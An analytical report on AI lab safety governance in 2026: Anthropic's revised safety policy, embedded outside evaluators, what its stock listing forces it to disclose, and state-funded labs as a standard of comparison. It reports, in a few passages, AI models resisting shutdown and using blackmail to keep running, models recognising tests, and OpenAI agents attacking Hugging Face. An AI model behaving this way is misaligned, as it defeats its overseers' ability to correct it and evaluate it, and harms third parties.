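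Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This is the kind of progress the Roadmap should encourage, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

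### What Karnofsky thought had worked

Anthropic says the versions of its policy before 3.0 succeeded as a "forcing function", because a public promise gave teams across the company a reason to finish difficult safety work before a new model needed it. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, emphasised how much effort the stricter protections of 2025 had taken, and the company credits the policy with helping to get that work done.

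The same promise could also discourage honesty, because the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. The old policy also implied some security for later models that no company could achieve. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation strong enough to bind everyone. States and the European Union did build on those policies, but he now says sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

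Events in November 2026 partly supported the point about honesty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

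Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, even at a lower threshold for automated research. It no longer promises to make that case. Anthropic told the public more about the danger, perhaps because the declaration now commits it to less, which would be consistent with Karnofsky's argument.

### Objections to the change

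Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop. One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Some people now have less confidence in the new promises too.

Karnofsky replies that his own writing on such commitments had always discussed escape clauses and had relied on governments acting eventually. He also thinks that anyone inventing a new kind of policy should expect to change it fundamentally. This is a fair defence of what he wrote, but it doesn't address the complaint about what his colleagues had led people to believe.

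GovAI's view became more favourable as it studied the change. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company had kept its promise to do so and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI therefore preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why. But it also expects that a lab will attract less attention by releasing a model and admitting that the risk is unacceptable than by pausing. A pause would have shown governments and rivals that the lab was willing to make sacrifices for its beliefs.

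GovAI also objects that Anthropic hasn't followed its own argument far enough. If acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it has. It could also have made more commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on the goals in its Roadmap.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has criticised the race to the top more generally. He argues that a leading lab may lead some rivals to raise their standards, but that some dangers require every lab to take precautions, and competition doesn't ensure that they all will. Anthropic now says much the same about the most demanding safeguards, so the disagreement is over how much a leader can still achieve with less demanding ones.

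### The pledge to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models and committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the promise the same day.

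Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Amodei added continuous access, on roughly the terms an employee would have.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, his call to slow down also won support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. But a lab can back a slowdown without slowing down. METR estimated in November that scores for Anthropic's own models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

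### Who has carried it out

Anthropic moved first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and with Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Apollo and Transluce have published details of their terms, which the table compares with METR's at Anthropic.

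| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can ask for redactions in set categories but can't block publication | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

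*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the six evaluators also work under "scoped rules of access". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

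Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that talking with employees helps evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

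The programme had started badly. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right about the firings, evaluators learn little from employees who are afraid to speak, as Balesni said former colleagues had become.

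Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and the work they planned, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He still expected METR and the others to produce valuable findings, and hoped that OpenAI would treat the pilot as a step towards full access. His assessment seems right for now. Anthropic says it has begun to do what Amodei promised, while OpenAI has begun something narrower.

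### What moved OpenAI

Altman's promise is unusually clear evidence of one lab influencing another. He made it in direct response to Anthropic's, on the same day, and used its distinctive term, "employee-like access."

The reasons for the programme are less clear. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connects the assessments to the White House Accord of 29 September, in which it and other companies agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did so without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The company was also under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, which METR had already helped to investigate. OpenAI might well have invited evaluators in without Anthropic's example. It hasn't given them access like an employee's, which was the one part that only Anthropic had proposed.

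### How much the evaluators can check

Anthropic's higher standard has its own weaknesses. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

Commercial ties are also a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, though some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

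METR's work in November shows both what such access can achieve and how a lab can limit it. METR published conclusions that were awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, which suggests it was not too close to the company to criticise it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of what it saw.

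Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the assessment had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The assessment is therefore an example of outside access that did not result from the pledge.

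Anthropic has also slowed its development of new models a little on its own. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports a six-week delay until January, when the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He has moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. The White House Accord did not ask for a delay, so if a rival announces one, Anthropic's example is more likely to be the reason than it was with the evaluators.

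## What a stock-market listing forces a lab to disclose

Anthropic can rewrite the safety framework it wrote for itself, but since its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, it has also had to follow disclosure rules that it can't change. WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026) reports that its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, was the biggest on record. OpenAI announced in June that it had sent a confidential draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

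A lab's stock-market listing can raise the industry's transparency standard only if the listing rules force the lab to disclose safety information it would otherwise have kept private. Rivals must then have a reason to match that disclosure.

### How the rules work

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. In it, the company describes its business, accounts, owners and managers, and the main risks to investors. SEC staff check the drafts for missing or misleading information and can ask for changes, but they don't judge whether the company's products are safe.

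Once the shares trade, the company must publish audited accounts every year and shorter reports in between. It must also file a separate report on certain events, such as the departure of the chief executive or a large acquisition, usually within four business days. In 2023 the SEC added material cyberattacks to the list.

What a listed lab must disclose depends largely on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

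Investors who buy in the offering can sue if the S-1 contains a material falsehood or leaves out something the rules require, and they don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they took reasonable care. For later statements, including those on a company's website, investors generally have to prove the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

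These suits can be about safety. In April 2010 an explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, arguing that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million to settle. Similarly, if a listed lab's system card claimed that a model had passed a test it had failed, and the share price dropped when the truth came out, shareholders could sue over the loss. Investors in a private lab can also sue for fraud, but there are fewer of them, and their shares don't have a price that moves every day with the news.

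### Harm that costs the company nothing

Under the materiality test, a danger matters according to how much it would cost the company. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 2% chance that one of its models will do $100 billion of damage next year. If courts would make the lab pay for the damage, the expected loss is $2 billion, and investors would want to know about it. But if the victims couldn't prove which lab's model was responsible, the lab might lose only $1 billion in legal fees and lost sales. The expected loss would then be $20 million, which is small for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, even though the danger to the public is the same.

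The table applies the test to some events at an imaginary listed lab.

| What happens | Would the lab have to tell investors? |
|---|---|
| A customer that provides 15% of revenue leaves | Almost certainly |
| Hackers steal the weights of its best model | Probably, because others could then sell the same product |
| A test suggests that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen | Only if this threatens a launch, a contract or a lawsuit, or contradicts something the lab has told investors |
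| Criminals use the model in attacks that nobody traces back to it | Probably not |
| The lab halves its safety research to train models faster | Probably not, unless its reputation for safety brings in much of its business |

The last row matters for a race to the top. Anthropic warned in its filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Because Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab, evidence that it is careless could well be material, while the same evidence about a lab with no reputation for care might not be. Securities law may therefore require a lab with higher standards to disclose more about safety than its rivals, even if all of them are listed.

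A company doesn't have to publish every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth does. Under that rule, a lab would run less legal risk by publishing no test results than by publishing three reassuring ones and leaving out an alarming fourth.

### What Anthropic told investors

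Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 335 pages in the filing, 93 of them (about 28%) on "risk factors", the things that could hurt the shareholders' investment. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, listed in June, and its filing has 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250 (at most 15%).

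A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour, because listing a risk also protects the company. Shareholders can't easily claim later that it hid the danger. The SEC considers long lists enough of a problem that since 2020 it has required a short summary whenever the risk factors run past 15 pages. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

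But some of the risks Anthropic listed are unusual. The company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to keep running. It warned that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or fix, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them.

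Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed a September draft of the filing, in which Anthropic conceded that a model's possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in the filing that effects on users' mental health and cognitive development are "not yet fully understood", and that it may discover some capabilities only after releasing a model.

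Anthropic's system cards had already disclosed the blackmail and described models that notice when they are being tested. Much of the new information was financial. For example, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. This also matters for safety, because a company without enough insurance may be unable to compensate its victims.

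The September draft prospectus did not include how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Earlier that month, however, the company had said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. The public therefore learned more about Anthropic's resources for safety research from a voluntary disclosure than from the draft prospectus.

Anthropic did make one important statement about safety during the offering period. Zinner reported that the company told investors in November it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. This mattered to investors because faster progress could make the company more valuable as well as more dangerous.

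### Who controls the company

The filing also disclosed how voting power is divided. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them on ordinary matters. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors.

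According to Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the founders keep their majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Hiltzik thinks it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use their own majority on the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing at length, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the founders' intentions matter more to Anthropic's safety policy than what its shareholders or trustees want.

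### What the filing says about rivals and pacing

Anthropic described its rivals as a danger to its shareholders. It warned that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, and that the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures similar to its own.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic concedes that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. The models of AI races make the same assumption, and Anthropic has stated it in a document over which investors can sue.

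The September draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Mowshowitz takes the final S-1 to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

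### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic tried to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats keeping AI under human control as a mostly routine problem. In his view, it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

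The objection is partly right, because Anthropic did not conceal the subject. Wang and Soni write that few if any public companies have ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction. But "could" can mean one chance in a million or one in two. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. An investor who read only the warnings quoted from the filing could not tell that one of the company's own safety researchers thinks the danger is that large.

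This is partly because risk factors tell investors what could go wrong, and companies rarely attach probabilities to them. Anthropic may also have no agreed figure, and one researcher's estimate isn't the company's. Still, the format lists extinction alongside chip shortages and local opposition to data centres, which makes it easier to skim past.

The complaint about costs is harder to settle. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing things Anthropic has done on principle, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these had a substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced the decision in several cases. Calvin cites about $500 billion of computing deals and the loosening of Anthropic's safety policy in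 February 2026 as evidence to the contrary.

If Anthropic is willing to let safety measures slow it down, it had a commercial reason to say so quietly. It is legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against its public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. But the warning that safety measures may slow the company down also helps Anthropic, because a shareholder who sues over a delayed model will have to explain why they bought the shares after reading it.

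On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more than the S-1 does, as Mowshowitz reads it. In a message carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," and promised not to bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic's six-week delay in developing new models, which its rivals did not match, fits that promise better than the filing. So Mowshowitz seems to be right, at least in a small way, that the S-1 understated what the company would do alone.

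### How one filing could move the next

OpenAI's lawyers can now work from Anthropic's disclosures, and they have a strong reason to do so. If they left out a risk that Anthropic had listed and the harm occurred, the omission would be the first thing shareholders brought up in court. Investors will also compare the two companies' disclosures. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026) cites an analysis by PitchBook, a financial data company, which expected Anthropic's disclosures to set a benchmark that could limit what OpenAI can charge for its shares. An analyst who knows that Anthropic doubts it can insure itself fully may ask what insurance OpenAI has.

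Investors will compare labs most closely on matters that affect the share price. Extinction is an extreme example of a risk that doesn't. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Moving money from a careless lab to a careful one wouldn't make an investor any safer from that outcome, so investors have little reason to compare labs on it.

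It should be possible to tell whether OpenAI follows Anthropic, because the record will be more complete than in most other cases of possible influence among AI labs. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own about a week later, so neither could have copied the other's. Before an IPO, a company has to publish its S-1 and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Readers can then compare OpenAI's June draft with the versions it wrote after October. If OpenAI adds a passage on models that recognise tests, in language close to Anthropic's, imitation is a likely reason. SEC staff might also have asked for the change, but readers could probably check, since the agency normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after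 its review ends.

SpaceX is a second case to watch because its next annual report could be a response to Anthropic's S-1. Its existing 38 pages can't be, since SpaceX went public before the S-1 appeared.

Copied warnings may not be very informative, because a careless lab can print the same sentence as a careful one. Investors would need a number, such as the share of computing power used for safety or the count of serious incidents in a year. Anthropic's draft included no figure for safety spending that rivals would have to match.

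### Cautious lawyers

Listing can also make a lab disclose less. American courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague assurances, such as a claim to take safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A precise claim that turns out to be false carries more legal risk. A lawyer protecting a listed lab will therefore prefer "we invest significantly in safety" to "we spend 6% of our research computing on safety". Even Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary may be too vague to enforce, since Anthropic decides what is necessary.

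While a company is preparing to sell shares, the law also restricts what it can say to promote them. Anthropic cited these quiet-period rules when it declined to answer Hiltzik's questions about its prospectus. During the same months, however, it let embedded evaluators work inside the company and allowed METR to publish an awkward assessment of its research, though with heavy redactions. At least in the run-up to its listing, Anthropic disclosed more than its rivals despite its legal caution.

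### Pressure to grow

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so a full year at that rate would bring in slightly less than the amount due. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A long pause in releases would therefore hurt revenue quickly if rivals kept releasing better models.

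A listing adds to this pressure, because a disappointing quarter shows up in the share price within minutes, and employees who own shares will notice. But Anthropic signed most of these commitments while it was private. It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it needed for the next year's commitments, and the offering brought in about $79 billion more. The new shareholders also can't vote the founders out. This structure, which Hiltzik criticises for leaving investors powerless, makes it easier for the founders to accept a bad quarter for the sake of safety, if they want to.

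The first day's trading is weak evidence of whether candour about risks deters investors. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Ninety-three pages of warnings evidently did not put buyers off, which might reassure a rival that it can be candid and still attract investors. It might equally mean that investors took the warnings for standard legal language.

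### Listed companies that did not lead

Google has been publicly listed since 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, since 2012. Neither leads on AI transparency, as the 2025 index showed. Alphabet's duties to investors did not stop Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card.

Size is one reason Alphabet and Meta can disclose a lot about their advertising business and comparatively little about their models. A loss of $2 billion would be serious for a company that earns $17 billion a quarter, but a company several times larger, whose profits come mostly from advertising, could more easily treat it as immaterial. Anthropic told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from AI, so it has almost no other business whose results could mask an AI problem. The first listing of a lab that works only on AI may therefore reveal facts that two decades of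 Alphabet's reports did not.

Google's history is also a reason not to rely on the principles a company states in its prospectus. Hiltzik recalls that its founders' motto at the time of the IPO was "Don't be evil". Within eight years, the Federal Trade Commission had twice charged the company with violating users' privacy. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing and paid a $22.5 million penalty in the second.

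### Bonding

Companies sometimes choose stricter rules than they have to. In the 1990s hundreds of foreign companies listed their shares in New York as well as at home, although this exposed them to American regulators and lawsuits. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 1999 that the exposure was part of the attraction. In countries where the law protected small shareholders poorly, investors feared that a controlling family would take the profits for itself. A company that submitted to American law could convince investors that this would not happen, and so raise money more cheaply. Coffee called this bonding, and discussed it again in *Racing Towards the Top?* (2002).

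Investors valued foreign companies more highly if they had an American listing. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004), in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?*, compared foreign companies at the end of 1997 by their Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Companies with any kind of American listing had a ratio 16.5% higher than companies from the same country without one. For those on the major exchanges, where the rules are strictest, the difference was 37%, and it persisted after the researchers allowed for other characteristics of the companies and countries.

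That doesn't prove that the stricter rules created the value. Companies with good prospects need more capital, so they have more reason to list in New York, and they would be worth more anyway. *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (Siegel, 2005) also found that the SEC and small shareholders had rarely enforced American law effectively against foreign companies. Some insiders at Mexican companies listed in New York took company assets and went unpunished. But the listed Mexican companies that came through an economic downturn with a clean record gained better long-term access to outside finance. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the success of these listings better than the law did.

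Judging by Siegel's evidence, listing alone wouldn't earn Anthropic much trust. It could earn trust by publishing something that hurts its share price when it could have kept quiet. A rival that wanted the same trust would then have to list too, or find some other way to make its claims believable. The investors in these studies were worried about theft from shareholders, so the evidence doesn't show that a listing makes promises to the wider public more credible.

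### Thirty years of example, then a law

From 1934, companies listed on American stock exchanges had to publish regular financial reports, but companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange, did not. In 1964 Congress extended the rules to larger over-the-counter companies, at first those with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. They had to register with the SEC, publish audited accounts, inform shareholders properly before votes, and report share dealing by insiders.

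*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares the over-the-counter companies that the amendments brought under disclosure rules with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, which the amendments didn't affect. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of the listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%. They also rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

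Shareholders therefore seem to have valued disclosure highly. Yet the most affected companies had not disclosed voluntarily, even though their exchange-listed competitors had been disclosing for three decades. The basic theory of unravelling predicts that they would have. A likely explanation is that managers decide what to disclose and may have benefited from secrecy even when their shareholders lost by it. The researchers suggest that the law made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, although they can't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders. A lab's executives may have a similar reason to prefer secrecy, because they would bear the embarrassment of a bad safety report while others received the benefits of disclosure.

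### Safety records in financial reports

The 1964 study measured gains to shareholders, but a later law offers a better test of whether securities disclosure can protect other people. After the explosion at Massey's mine, Congress required companies to include the safety violations and deaths at their mines in their SEC reports. A government website already published those records, so the law mainly changed where people would see them.

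Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with other mines. Safety citations and injuries each fell by more than a tenth at the SEC-reporting owners' mines relative to the others. Productivity fell slightly, which suggests that the owners shifted some effort from digging coal to safety. Investors also reacted to the reports, and the researchers think greater awareness of safety problems plausibly explains the results.

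This gives some hope that a stock-market listing can make AI safer. But miners' injuries are frequent and government inspectors record them in the same way at every mine, while AI labs have no equivalent record to put in their annual reports. Congress also had to specify the information it wanted, which suggests that the materiality test alone had not led mining companies to disclose it.

### Companies that leave

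A company may be able to escape a disclosure rule it dislikes. In the late 1990s, many small American companies had their shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service that did not require them to file reports with the SEC. A rule phased in between July 1999 and June 2000 limited the Bulletin Board to companies that filed. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left rather than start filing. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, where the rules were looser but their shares were harder to trade.

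Companies that had already been filing before the change saw their share prices rise, and their shares became permanently easier to trade, probably because investors trusted the Bulletin Board more once the secretive companies had gone. The average standard on the Bulletin Board rose mainly because companies left. Similarly, if listed AI labs have to disclose more, the listed group may look better while the least open labs stay private.

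The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made it more expensive to be a public company. It required managers to assess their companies' financial controls and, at larger companies, required auditors to check the assessment. Companies with fewer than 300 registered shareholders could avoid these requirements by "going dark", meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade informally.

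*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) covers about 480 companies that stopped reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1998 and 2004 while their shares continued to trade. The number doing so jumped after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Share prices fell by roughly 10% on average when a company announced its decision, as outside investors treated the loss of information as bad news. Many of the companies were in financial trouble and wanted to save money. At others, particularly those with weak governance, the evidence suggested that controlling insiders wanted less scrutiny.

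Anthropic has far too many shareholders to do the same. For the leading labs, the practical way to avoid the rules is to put off listing. When OpenAI discussed delaying its listing in June, it said it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company", according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). It didn't say what those things were, and the market was also volatile at the time, so the delay isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid disclosure.

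How long a lab can put off listing depends on its need for money. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010) that foreign companies gave up their American registration after 2002 mainly because they no longer needed outside funds to grow. Frontier labs need enormous sums, which should draw them towards the stock market, but private investors have so far been able to supply the money. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March 2026, more than Anthropic raised from its IPO and the accompanying private share sale combined. By December OpenAI was asking private investors for no more than $20 billion, after interest in a larger round at a higher valuation fell short. If private money stays harder to find, OpenAI will have more reason to accept the disclosure that comes with a listing.

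## A state-funded lab as a standard of comparison

Stock-market rules apply only to labs that list their shares. A government that wants more openness can instead fund its own lab, without ordering private labs to do anything. If the public lab publishes how it trained a good model, customers and officials can ask the companies why they don't do the same.

Governments tried using a public competitor as a standard of comparison for private firms in American electricity in the 1930s and in human genome sequencing in the 1990s. In both cases it supplied almost the same product as the private firms, which no state-funded AI lab can yet do.

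### Judging a firm by other firms' costs

A company with a local monopoly knows its costs far better than the regulator who sets its prices. If the regulator lets it charge whatever covers those costs, the company has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed instead tying each firm's price to the costs of identical firms.

Suppose three electricity companies serve three similar towns, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other two. The figures are in cents per unit of electricity.

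| Company | Own cost | Price it receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

If A cuts its cost to 7, its price stays at 8.5 and it earns 1.5 instead of losing 1.5. But B's price drops to 7.5 and C's to 8, so B now loses money and C only breaks even, which gives both a new reason to cut costs. Each company keeps everything it saves, so if it sells 100 million units a year, it will pay up to $1 million a year to cut its cost by a cent. The saving is worth the same amount to society, so Shleifer's firms choose the efficient amount of cost-cutting.

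The three companies could defeat the scheme by agreeing to keep their costs at 10, since each would then receive 10. A public company that stays out of the agreement spoils it. If C is public and its costs are 8, A and B receive 9 and lose a cent on every unit.

The scheme also needs a fair comparison. Shleifer shows that it can work when firms differ, as long as the regulator can observe and adjust for the differences. His example is Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, which paid hospitals in a similar way, with patients grouped by diagnosis.

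Nobody sets AI prices like this, but a government department could refuse to buy from any lab that discloses less than the average of its rivals. It would then have to allow for how much each lab stands to lose by disclosing. IBM's high transparency score is hard to compare with other labs' scores for this reason, since IBM is not at the frontier and may have less to lose.

### A competitor that doesn't maximise profit

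A public firm can also affect private ones by competing for their customers. Economists call a market with both kinds of firm a mixed oligopoly. According to the survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, the usual reason for having a public firm in such a market is that it aims to improve social welfare and so can act as a regulatory instrument.

Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the number of units sold, and a firm's 10th unit costs 10 to make, its 20th costs 20, and so on. Two profit-seeking firms will sell 25 units each, at a price of 50. If one of them becomes state-owned, it will expand until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. It then sells 40 units, the private firm cuts back to 20, and the price falls to 40. Without any regulation, the private firm's profit drops from about 938 to 600.

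The private firm survives here because costs rise with output. If both firms had the same constant cost per unit, the public firm would sell at that cost and the private one would make no profit. *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation* notes that the standard models avoid this by assuming rising costs or a less efficient public firm. It finds that the two can also coexist without those assumptions if the public firm cares about how the gains are shared.

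Competition on quality is less predictable. A private firm that offers the same quality as a public one has to match its low price, so it may do better by offering something different. Some economic models have two stable outcomes, one in which the public firm offers the higher quality and one in which the private firm does. If openness is a kind of quality, a very open public lab could attract the customers who care most about it. The companies would then be left with customers who care less, and could become more secretive.

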